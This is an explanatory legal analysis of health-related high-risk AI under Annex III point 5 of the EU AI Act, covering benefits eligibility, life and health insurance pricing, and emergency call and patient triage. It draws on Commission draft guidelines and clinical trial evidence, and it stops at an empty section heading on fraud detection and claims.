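# Health-related high-risk AI outside medical device law: Annex III, point 5 of the EU AI Act

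## Two routes to high-risk status, and where medical device law ends

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems but imposes duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Most of these duties fall on the provider, who develops an AI system (or has it developed) and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Some fall on the deployer, an organisation that uses the system under its authority, such as a hospital, a dispatch centre or an insurer.

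Much health AI, such as software that reads scans, comes under EU medical device law, and the AI Act builds on that law. But a system can affect a person's health without being a medical device. It may influence how soon an ambulance arrives, whether a public authority pays for home care, or what someone pays for health insurance. The Act reaches such systems through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. Point 5 of the list deals with essential services, and three of its four entries bear on health (the other, point 5(b), is about credit scoring):

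- Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services, including healthcare services", and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.
- Point 5(c) covers "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) in life and health insurance.
- Point 5(d) covers systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls", systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

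The health entries grew during the negotiations. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 covered public benefits and the dispatch of emergency services, including medical aid, but did not mention emergency calls, triage, insurance or healthcare as a benefit. The Council's position of December 2022 added life and health insurance but exempted small firms' own systems, an exemption the final Act lacks. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 wrote healthcare services into the entry on public benefits and added the classification of emergency calls and the triage of emergency patients. Parliament also proposed covering decisions on eligibility for life or health insurance, but the final Act follows the Council's wording on risk assessment and pricing.

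### What counts as a medical device

Regulation (EU) 2017/745 governs medical devices, which Article 2(1) defines as instruments, implants, software and other articles that the manufacturer intends for use on human beings for a medical purpose. Those purposes include the "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease", similar purposes for injuries and disabilities, and the investigation or modification of the anatomy or of a bodily process. Medicines fall outside the definition because they act mainly by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means. General-purpose software used in hospitals and lifestyle and well-being apps also fall outside it. A separate regulation, 2017/746, covers tests on samples taken from the body and has its own classes.

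Medical devices fall into four risk classes, rising from I through IIa and IIb to III. In class I, the manufacturer normally checks the device and declares its conformity alone. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before they reach the market.

Rule 11, in Annex VIII of the regulation, assigns software to these classes. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration of health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration of health. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger.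 All other software is in class I, which includes very little software with a diagnostic or therapeutic role.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together experts from the national authorities, explains how to apply these rules in its guidance MDCG 2019-11, revised in 2025. A developer first asks whether the software does more with data than store, archive, transmit or simply search it. The developer then asks whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients and for a medical purpose of the kind listed in Article 2(1). A hospital system for admissions, appointments and billing fails this test, as does a tool that only produces population statistics. For software that passes, the group relates Rule 11 to an international grid based on how serious the patient's situation is and how much weight the output carries in the clinical decision. Software that diagnoses in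 a critical situation is in class III, and software that only informs the care of a mild condition is in class IIa. One of the group's few examples of class I is an app that calculates a user's fertile days to help with conception.

Most systems covered by point 5 clearly fall outside this definition. An insurer's pricing model predicts costs or deaths for a commercial purpose, and a benefits authority's eligibility tool is used for administration. Triage systems are harder to classify, because ranking patients by urgency can come close to diagnosis.

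### How the Act sorts a system

Article 6 of the AI Act connects it to medical device law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed official interpretation of the article so far. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026. The original deadline was in February (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that the Commission might still revise the text after its consultation, which ran until 23 June.

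There is no sign of a final version as of early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), which summarises member states' discussion of the Act's implementation on 18 November, does not mention one. Neither does *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), from six days later. Two news items that don't mention a final version are weak evidence that none exists, but for now providers have only the draft to work from.

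The Annex I route, under Article 6(1), has two conditions, and the European Commission stresses that both must hold. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which for a medical device must involve a notified body. Annex I includes both medical device regulations. The Annex III route, under Article 6(2), depends only on whether Annex III lists the system's use.

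| Type of system | Notified body needed? | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device software in class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | High-risk through the Annex I route, and possibly through Annex III as well |
| Medical device software in class I | Normally no | High-risk only if Annex III lists its use |
| Device that a hospital builds for its own use under Article 5(5) of Regulation 2017/745 | No | High-risk only if Annex III lists its use |
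| Software that is not a medical device | No | High-risk only if Annex III lists its use |

MDCG 2025-6, joint guidance issued in June 2025 by the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, the Act's forum of member state representatives, confirms the notified body test. Ordinary class I devices fall outside Article 6(1), while devices in class IIa and above fall within it if they contain AI. High-risk status under the AI Act does not in turn raise a device's class under medical device law. The European Commission makes the same point in its draft, citing a recital under which the Act builds on the risk classes of product law without changing them.

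A system can meet both tests. Article 6(2) begins with the words "In addition to", so a class IIb device for triaging emergency patients is high-risk under both Article 6(1) and Annex III. The exemption for minor tasks, discussed below, applies only to the Annex III route, so a provider that relied on it for such a device would still have a high-risk system under Article 6(1).

The draft quotes the original definition of a safety component, which is now out of date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (from here on, the 2026 amending regulation), has since narrowed it. Its recitals tie a safety function to the provider's intention to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, and exclude functions that only assist users, improve performance or make a service more efficient. The change matters more for AI inside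 a larger device, such as a feature that only speeds up an instrument's workflow, than for stand-alone medical software, which is itself the regulated product.

### Why intended purpose decides

Medical device law and the AI Act both start from what the maker says a product is for. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The instructions, sales and promotional material, provider's statements and technical documentation are the evidence of that purpose. The provider must settle the intended purpose before marketing the system or putting it into service, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

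This gives providers a good deal of control, and the European Commission tries to limit abuse of it. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat its intended purpose as including them, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts the exclusion. For instance, a company could not advertise a general assistant to ambulance services with a demonstration of call ranking and then disclaim that use in the terms. Deployers can also change a system's status. A dispatch centre that repurposed an ordinary chatbot to rank emergency calls would take on the provider's obligations under Article 25(1).

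Splitting a system into parts does not avoid high-risk status either. If several AI components together materially influence a decision about an individual, the European Commission counts them as one system, even if some of them would be exempt alone. It applies the same reasoning to AI agents that work through linked actions. It excludes a component only if that component is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision.

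In the European Commission's view, a decision-support tool does not escape high-risk classification just because a doctor, call handler or official has the last word. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change the purpose or area for which the provider intends the system. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if meeting that requirement removed the high-risk status that triggers it. The Commission does accept that the type and degree of human involvement may help a provider argue against high-risk status by showing that the system performs only a minor task.

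### The filter, and why health scores rarely pass it

Article 6(3), the filter, lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk category even though its use is on the Annex III list. The provider makes this assessment itself, and the system needs to meet only one of four conditions. The European Commission considers that the filter should be read narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. Each condition has to be read in light of the general principle that the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. There is no separate test of harm, so proving that a scoring tool is very safe would not take it out of the category unless it also met one of the conditions.

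A system that performs a **narrow procedural task** may convert documents into text, sort them into fixed categories, find duplicates or flag incomplete forms. It may not make value judgements about the material. The Commission excludes systems that label data "useful" or "less useful", or that score or rank it.

To meet the condition of **improving a completed human activity**, a system must refine the result of work that a person has already finished. It may flag errors or contradictions, or link conclusions to the evidence. It does not meet the condition if it offers a substantially different solution, or if its changes would alter the rights or economic position of the people concerned.

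**Detecting patterns in past decisions.** Under this condition, the system may compare a completed human assessment with earlier ones and report discrepancies. A person may then change the decision after a proper review. The system may only examine past decisions, not derive criteria from them to propose a new assessment.

The **preparatory task** condition covers systems that index, search or link material before the assessment begins, or that supply general information such as the relevant legal provisions. The Commission considers a system's role decisive once it produces a recommendation or an evaluation of the specific case, and the condition then no longer applies.

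A tool might read a person's medical history and produce a frailty score from 0 to 100, which an official considers when deciding on public home care. This tool fails all four conditions, even if the official reads the whole file and often disagrees with the score. The score is not a procedural output, because the draft explicitly excludes scoring. No human assessment exists yet for the tool to improve or compare with earlier cases. The score is also more than preparation, because it evaluates a particular person.

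The exception for profiling would apply to it anyway. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law. The European Commission breaks that definition into three elements: automated processing, of personal data, to evaluate personal aspects of someone. An AI system always meets the first. Health is one of the personal aspects in the definition, along with others such as economic situation, reliability and behaviour. A system that computes a person's health score from their records therefore meets all three elements almost by definition.

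Grouping people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws a prediction or conclusion from it. A forecast of how many ambulances a district will need next weekend, made from aggregate figures, does not evaluate any particular person. However, the profiling exception can apply to a tool that never assesses a patient or applicant. In one of the draft's examples, a system checks recruitment decisions for deviations from past patterns and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters. It loses the exemption because it profiles the staff. A hospital tool that audited past triage decisions could lose the exemption for the same reason if it rated individual nurses.

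A provider that uses the filter avoids the duties for high-risk systems, but it must register the system in an EU database and document its reasoning, including why the system does not profile anyone. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act once a system is on the market, can ask for that document at any time. They can also reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to get around the rules.

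### When the rules apply

None of the high-risk obligations applies yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III route and on 2 August 2027 for the Annex I route, but the 2026 amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The wording suggests that the earlier date applies to a system that meets both tests, since it will already be high-risk under Annex III.

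The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to the European Parliament's briefing, European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Some deployers of Annex III systems must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. That duty also begins on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (2026).

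The Act generally does not apply to systems already on the market until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. The European Commission's draft sets the cut-off for existing systems at 2 August 2026, the original start date for Annex III. The draft predates the 2026 amending regulation, so a provider that wants to rely on this rule should check the cut-off against the amended Article 111.

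## Emergency calls, ambulance dispatch and patient triage

Point 5(d) covers emergency calls, the dispatch of help and the ranking of patients by urgency. The European Commission's draft guidelines divide it into five types of system. Three are straightforward: systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch first response services, and systems that set priorities in dispatching those services. The other two are described as dispatching "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", or setting priorities in dispatching them. This wording makes little sense, because dispatch centres send out ambulances, not triage systems.

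The Act's phrase "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems" ties triage to dispatching, so a literal reading would exclude software that ranks people already in a waiting room. But the European Commission treats triage systems that are not medical devices as high-risk in their own right, and one of its examples is a tool for emergency departments. A provider would therefore be unwise to rely on the literal reading.

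A smaller slip is that the Commission's introduction to the entry has "evaluate or classify" calls, while the Act has "evaluate and classify". A provider whose system evaluates calls without sorting them could try to argue from this difference that the entry does not cover it. The final guidelines may correct both points. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, the Commission moved its consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and plans to adopt the guidelines by the end of the year.

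### Emergency calls and dispatch decisions

The Act defines neither "emergency calls" nor "emergency first response services", so the European Commission draws on the European Electronic Communications Code, the EU's main telecoms law. Under the Code, an emergency communication is one between a member of the public and a public safety answering point to request help from the emergency services. It can be a text message or a video call. A public authority or a private organisation recognised by the member state may run the answering point.

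National law determines which organisations count as first response services, so the same dispatch software could be high-risk in one member state and not in another, at least for borderline services such as non-urgent patient transport. The Code describes first response services as those that give immediate and rapid assistance, particularly where there is a direct risk to life, health, property or the environment. The Act mentions police, firefighters and medical aid, and the Commission adds ambulance services, search and rescue, and centres that manage information about disasters.

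A system can fall under point 5(d) without handling any calls. According to the European Commission, a forecasting system is covered only if its provider specifically intends it for deciding when or where to send help. By that test, a system that forecasts ambulance demand during a heatwave would not be covered, but one that recommends where a dispatch centre should station its ambulances probably would be.

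### The Commission's examples

| Task | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Handling calls | Assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency; tool that flags urgent calls waiting in a queue | Transcriber that picks out relevant keywords |
| Planning a response | Wildfire tool that triggers dispatch or recommends how to allocate staff | General forecasts of floods or wildfires; tool that prepares information for pre-positioning firefighters (exempt through the filter) |
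| Managing patients | Emergency department prioritisation; mental health crisis chatbot | Appointment scheduling; estimates of healing time for bed planning |
| Working at the scene | None given | Display of casualties' locations and body temperatures (exempt through the filter) |

The distinction between the call assistant and the transcriber is the hardest to apply. Both convert speech to text and look for important words. The assistant also compares the call with earlier ones and helps the call-taker judge its severity, which the European Commission regards as evaluation. The transcriber only saves the caller from repeating things. But someone has to decide which keywords are relevant, and a transcriber that showed "not breathing" in red would also help the call-taker judge severity. A provider that wants to stay outside point 5(d) would be safer displaying the whole transcript without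 alerts or severity labels.

Transcription tools fall outside the entry, so the high-risk rules on accuracy would not apply to them, but a call-taker who relied on a bad transcript could miss a symptom. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) reviewed 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. In one, the best of three speech models had a word error rate of about 42%. In another, which used simulated French calls, training on similar calls reduced the rate to 16%.

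The European Commission does place the casualty display within point 5(d), because it is "linked to" triage, but exempts it because it only presents existing facts in a structured way. Its provider must therefore register it and document the exemption, which the transcriber's provider does not have to do. The reason for this difference is unclear, since both systems supply information to someone who then makes an urgent decision. The display could also easily lose its exemption. If it began to mark the casualties most likely to die, it would be evaluating them and probably profiling them too.

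The planning examples are also similar. The wildfire tool is high-risk even though it only supports staff. The exempt tool informs decisions about where to place firefighters, but analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm its output. People have the final say in both cases, so the difference seems to be how far the output amounts to a recommendation.

### Can software rank patients without assessing them?

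Three of the European Commission's high-risk examples are limited in nearly the same way. The emergency department tool, the mental health chatbot and a chatbot that triggers emergency services in medical institutions all work "without performing clinical assessment" or diagnostic functions. The Commission accepts that medical devices can fall under point 5(d) too, so this limit is not a condition for high-risk status. It seems meant to describe triage tools that are not medical devices. It is doubtful that many such tools exist. The mental health chatbot, for example, is supposed to "assess severity and urgency", and it is not obvious how it could do that for a person in crisis without a clinical assessment.

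There is a strong case that software that ranks patients by urgency is a medical device. The legal definition includes prediction and prognosis as well as diagnosis, and to rank patients the software has to estimate what may happen to each one if they wait. It does this for the benefit of individual patients, which is the other main part of the test for medical software.

The argument against classing triage tools as medical devices is that ordering a queue is a way of allocating staff and rooms. A tool can place one patient ahead of another without identifying a disease or suggesting a treatment, and a doctor will examine both anyway. The EU's legislators also listed triage separately in Annex III, which suggests that they did not expect device law to cover every triage tool. But the separate listing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a tool can qualify as high-risk through both device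 law and Annex III. The Commission's examples cannot settle the question either, since guidelines on the AI Act do not change the definition of a medical device.

The law firm Osborne Clarke writes in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) that a version of the emergency department tool would likely meet the device definition if it "provides additional clinical guidance for the benefit of individual patients". A tool that only ranks patients could therefore fall outside the definition. But if it ranks them using symptoms or vital signs, it is already drawing a clinical conclusion about each patient, even if it doesn't show that conclusion to anyone.

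Triage tools are most clearly outside device law when the only clinical data they use is a category that a nurse has already assigned. Many of these tools may not be AI under the Act, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, such as sorting patients by category and then by arrival time. Point 5(d) therefore probably adds few triage systems that device law does not already reach. It adds much more for calls and dispatch, where software, such as a tool that sends the nearest free ambulance, may have no medical purpose.

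### One triage tool in three versions

Suppose a company sells software that orders the waiting list in an emergency department. It uses the nurse's urgency category, arrival times and the number of free rooms and doctors. The software is AI because it has learned from past shifts which order keeps waiting times down, but it does not assess patients' conditions. If it is not a medical device, it is high-risk only under Annex III. The filter in Article 6(3) is unlikely to exempt it, because the Commission does not accept ranking as a narrow procedural task.

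The second version uses symptoms and vital signs to predict which patients will get worse. It is very likely a medical device, and if so, its class under Rule 11 would almost certainly require a notified body. Software that informs diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is at least class IIa, and the decision about who sees a doctor first is hard to separate from treatment. A company could argue that ordering a queue is not a therapeutic decision, but it would then struggle to explain why the software has a medical purpose. The realistic exception is a hospital that builds the tool for its own use under Article 5(5) of the medical device regulation.

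Under the European Commission's draft, a system within point 5(d) is high-risk under Annex III if Article 6(1) does not apply to it. The hospital's tool is therefore high-risk even though no notified body reviews it. Two later paragraphs on triage do not address this case, since they cover only devices that meet the conditions of Article 6(1) and systems that are not devices. Osborne Clarke goes further than the draft and suggests that class I status could not take any medical software out of the high-risk category. That is hard to reconcile with the joint guidance MDCG 2025-6, which places ordinary class I devices outside Article 6(1), but a triage tool is high-risk on either reading.

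In the third version, the company sells the same prediction software to other hospitals. The software now needs assessment by a notified body, and it is more likely to fall in class IIb or III than IIa, because a wrong ranking can delay treatment for a life-threatening condition. Article 6(1) applies. Annex III, which has an earlier deadline, also applies if the two routes overlap, as the Act's wording suggests. Osborne Clarke also reads the draft as allowing this overlap, although the draft presents Annex III as the rule for cases where Article 6(1) does not apply.

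Osborne Clarke also notes that proposed changes to device law could alter which software needs assessment by a notified body. If the changes moved commercial triage tools into class I, only point 5(d) would still make those tools high-risk.

### Evidence on calls and dispatch

The assistant in the Commission's example resembles a system that the emergency medical services in Copenhagen tested in 2018 and 2019. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of a model that analysed emergency calls and estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, dispatchers in the intervention group saw an alert. In the control group, the system recorded the alert but did not show it.

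The main analysis included 654 calls in which the model had flagged a real cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of these arrests when they received alerts and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Alerts did not make them faster. Across all 169,049 calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. But only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 2.7% more ambulances with lights and sirens. Downtime kept the model from processing about a quarter of the calls received during the trial.

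A more recent Swedish trial found a modest benefit. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. Their model gave each patient a risk score based on predicted outcomes such as abnormal findings on the ambulance's arrival, hospital admission and death. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved the most worrying. Dispatchers who saw the model's choice were right in 68.3% of 660 situations, compared with 62.5% of 585 for those who did not. Random choice would have been right 55.7% of the time.

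The result is fragile because the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that a different random seed for filling in missing data could put it on either side of the threshold. The team also stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500, partly because the study had to be included in a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may have repeated the randomisation when the first result was the control group.

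The Swedish figures support the Commission's refusal to exempt tools merely because a person makes the final decision. Dispatchers were free to disagree with the model, but seeing its choice changed who got the ambulance. They chose the patient with the highest risk score 80.9% of the time when they could see the model's choice, and 54.0% of the time when they could not.

These are the only two randomised trials in the review by Lee and colleagues, who rated the Swedish trial at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the Danish one. Eleven of the 18 studies built a model and tested it on past data. None of these tested the model on independent data from elsewhere or checked whether its predicted risks matched the real ones. Higher accuracy can also come with a more dangerous pattern of errors. One model was more accurate than call-centre specialists (60.8% against 47.6%) and overrated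 urgency less often, but it underrated urgency in 8.1% of cases, against 6.7% for the specialists.

### Evidence on triage

Under-triage, or underrating a patient's urgency, is the error most likely to cause harm, because it makes someone who is seriously ill wait. Estimates of its rate vary widely. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review from 2025, cites a rate of 8.9% from one study. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from 2026, gives a range from 2% to 17.2%, though the lowest figure may reflect a stricter definition. The 2026 review found no reports of serious adverse events caused by the tools. The Commission's draft gives no example of a primary care tool that tells people whether to go to an emergency department, so it is unclear whether such tools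 count as emergency triage.

General-purpose language models have done poorly at emergency triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' urgency ratings, based on the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, with those of the doctors on duty. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model, from DeepSeek, scored 0.467 and the worst, GPT-5 Instant, scored 0.176. The models generally rated patients as more urgent than the doctors had. Claude Sonnet 4, the best at choosing a clinic, was good at recognising eye patients but poor at identifying those who needed the shock room, where urgency matters most.

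All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The doctors' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because Nedos and colleagues did not check which patients later became seriously ill.

By contrast, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reported a benefit from AI triage. The Istanbul study compared a commercial AI system with two standard triage methods in 18,000 patients. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with the AI system than with the Manchester Triage System, a method widely used in Europe. An effect that large is hard to believe. The study covered 23 days at one hospital and excluded the patients in most immediate danger, who have the most to gain from good triage. It also doesn't clearly explain how patients were assigned to the three methods.

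There is even less evidence on bias. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on emergency department triage, looking for bias across combinations of sex and race. The models coped better than conventional machine learning with missing or unfamiliar data, but they also showed bias. The Swedish team found that neither age nor sex helped to predict how ill patients were once the risk score was known. Earlier research cited by Nedos and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic patients often receive less urgent ratings than white patients, so a model trained on past ratings could learn the same pattern. Nedos and colleagues could not test for this in Thessaloniki because the hospital does not record ethnicity.

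## Eligibility for public healthcare and the pricing of life and health insurance

Point 5(a) deals with whether someone gets publicly funded care or benefits at all, and how much. This question comes before triage, which settles who gets help first. Point 5(c) deals with the terms on which people can buy life and health insurance. The European Commission reads point 5(a) as covering almost every step of a decision on benefits, but it reads point 5(c) more narrowly, as applying only until a customer makes a claim.

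### What makes a benefits system high-risk

A system falls under point 5(a) only if its provider intends it for use by a public authority or on an authority's behalf. The Act does not define "public authority", so the European Commission uses the interpretation in *Fish Legal*, a Court of Justice judgment about access to environmental information. The term covers administrative bodies at every level of government. It also covers organisations, including private companies, that provide services of public interest and have special powers that ordinary private law would not give them. Point 5(a) would cover a company that assesses home-care applications for a town council even without such powers, because the company acts on the council's behalf. It normally would not cover a private hospital choosing among paying patients.

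The benefit or service must also be essential. Recital 58 of the Act describes essential benefits as those people need to take full part in society or improve their standard of living. The Commission's list includes healthcare services such as long-term care, sickness, maternity and invalidity benefits, and payments for accidents at work. It leaves out tax remission because a tax break is not a benefit or service. On that reasoning, a system that checks tax deductions for medical bills would fall outside the entry.

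Finally, the system must either evaluate a person's eligibility or help to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim the benefit, but it need not do both. Eligibility covers both the right to a benefit and its level, and an evaluation made after a provisional decision also counts. Point 5(a) does not mention refusing a benefit, but Recital 58 does, and the Commission interprets the point as covering refusal. Systems that grant benefits after a positive evaluation are also high-risk, since the authority may later cut the benefit or demand the money back if the evaluation was wrong.

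### From finding facts to judging cases

The European Commission treats two kinds of preventive-care tool differently. A tool that sends personalised invitations to screening, such as mammograms, and checks whether each person is eligible is high-risk, even though nobody has applied for anything. A tool that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside point 5(a), provided that nobody uses its output to prioritise people, exclude them or otherwise influence their access. That condition is hard to meet. If a clinic has 500 appointments and the tool identifies 2,000 people, someone has to choose among them, and any score the tool produces is the obvious way to do it.

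Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends on what the case handler can ask it. A chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits is high-risk, because its answers materially influence the decision. A chatbot that only retrieves facts, such as the applicant's age, is within point 5(a) but exempt through the filter, as long as the handler reviews the information. Suppose a care allowance requires six months of daily help. The same chatbot could easily answer when the applicant first reported needing help, which is a question of fact, and whether the applicant meets the six-month condition, which requires an evaluation. A provider that wanted the exemption would have to make the chatbot refuse the second question.

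Systems that allocate home-care hours are high-risk, even where everyone has already qualified and the authority is only dividing up a limited number of hours. Point 5(a) does not mention priority, but a person given low priority may in practice get nothing. The Commission takes a similar view of a tool that decides which healthcare applications an outside body should examine more closely. Point 5(a) does not cover a tool that only works out which office should handle an application.

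The exemption for summaries of medical reports is harder to justify. The Commission allows it because the system only condenses the reports, and the case handler must review the relevant information in them before deciding. But a summary has to omit information, so the system in effect assesses how useful each sentence is, which the filter normally rules out. If a 40-page file mentions two falls and the summary omits them, an official could underestimate how much help the person needs. The safeguard works only if officials go back to the reports, which takes up much of the time the summary saved.

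### Risk scores for benefit claimants

A system that flags applications for sickness benefit as possibly fraudulent is high-risk too. Even if an official decides whether there was fraud, the flag influences who faces scrutiny, delay or refusal. A French system shows how such scoring works, although it concerns family benefits. Documented European cases involving access to healthcare itself are harder to find.

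The French family benefits fund gives claimants a risk score, which helps it choose whom to investigate. The parliamentarian Catherine Couturier described the method in a written question to the government, *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*. Each variable gets a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89. The system adds these up and converts the raw score into a risk score between 0 and 1.

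This is the form of a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities. If the fund uses the usual conversion, a characteristic with a coefficient of +0.89 multiplies the odds of the predicted outcome by about 2.4, and one with −0.81 cuts them by more than half.

Couturier cited a November 2023 report by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, which accused the fund of discriminating against people in the most precarious circumstances. Fifteen organisations, including a disability association, brought a case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Ten more have since joined them, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF*. The fund also pays France's allowance for disabled adults, so its decisions affect people whose benefits depend on their health.

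### Which insurance systems count

Point 5(c) refers to "risk assessment and pricing", and the European Commission defines the two separately. Risk assessment means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse, revoke or deliver cover, and on what terms. Those terms include exclusions, limits and deductibles (the part of a cost that the customer pays). Pricing means the methods and criteria that determine the premium.

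A system is covered if it does either risk assessment or pricing, even though the provision joins the two with "and". The Commission reasons that a risk assessment alone can lead an insurer to refuse someone before setting a price. It gives no separate reason for covering pricing alone, but a premium that someone cannot afford has much the same effect as a refusal.

| Product | Within point 5(c)? | Reason or condition |
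|---|---|---|
| Life insurance | Yes | Includes the classes of life insurance in the Solvency II Directive, the EU's main law on insurers |
| Accident and sickness insurance | Yes | Usually pays for medical treatment |
| Private long-term care insurance | Yes | Counts as a health insurance service |
| Credit life insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies | Yes | Counts as life insurance even though it protects a loan |
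| Statutory health insurance | Yes | Only if the system assesses or prices individuals |
| Private health insurance on top of universal public care | Yes | Remains an essential private service |
| Personal pensions | Yes | Can significantly affect people's livelihood in old age |
| Insurance-based investment products | No | Not life or health insurance for this purpose |
| Car and home insurance | No | Other types of insurance |

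Point 5(c) will often have little application to statutory health insurance, because a fund that must accept everyone and sets contributions by income neither assesses nor prices individual risk. The fund's decisions about care may still fall under point 5(a).

PensionsEurope (2026), which represents pension funds, objects to the inclusion of pensions because point 5(c) does not mention them and guidance cannot add them. This objection is serious because Annex III is a closed list. The Commission relies on the effect of pensions on people's livelihoods, but a product's importance is not enough to bring it within the list.

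Solvency II treats life policies linked to investment funds as life insurance, but many of these policies are also insurance-based investment products, which the Commission excludes. An insurer may ask the same health questions whether or not a life policy is excluded. In *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the Actuarial Association of Europe warned more generally that the same model, applied to the same risk, could be high-risk under one legal form of product but not under another. It wants the Commission to look at the substance of the risk instead of the product's label.

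### One premium, step by step

Suppose someone applies for private health insurance. The insurer expects people of the applicant's age to cost €1,200 a year on average. From a health questionnaire, an AI system estimates that this applicant will cost 1.4 times as much. The insurer then adds a loading of 15% for expenses and profit:

€1,200 × 1.4 × 1.15 = €1,932

Estimating the factor of 1.4, which brings the expected cost to €1,680, is risk assessment. Adding the €252 loading to get the premium is pricing. If the AI system only estimates the factor and an employee calculates the premium from it, the system is still high-risk. The same is true if the insurer refuses everyone with a factor above 2 and so never sets a premium for them.

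An AI system that produced the €1,200 figure as the basis for premiums would probably also be high-risk, even though the figure describes a group and not a person. One of the European Commission's high-risk examples is a system that predicts the yearly medical cost of a risk group as the basis for its members' premium.

The loading can also matter. A fixed 15% is simple arithmetic. If an AI system raised it to 25% for customers who seemed unlikely to shop around, the premium would be €2,100 for the same risk, and the system would be setting prices without assessing risk. The Actuarial Association of Europe suggests that this practice, known as behavioural price optimisation, may need clearer safeguards.

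The association would, however, like to exempt AI that does only preparatory work. Its example is a system that clusters claims data to inform the risk groups. A transparent method under human supervision then sets the premiums. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the Commission's stance against splitting a system into parts. The filter is also unlikely to exempt individual pricing, which the association accepts plausibly involves profiling.

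### Fraud detection, product design and claims

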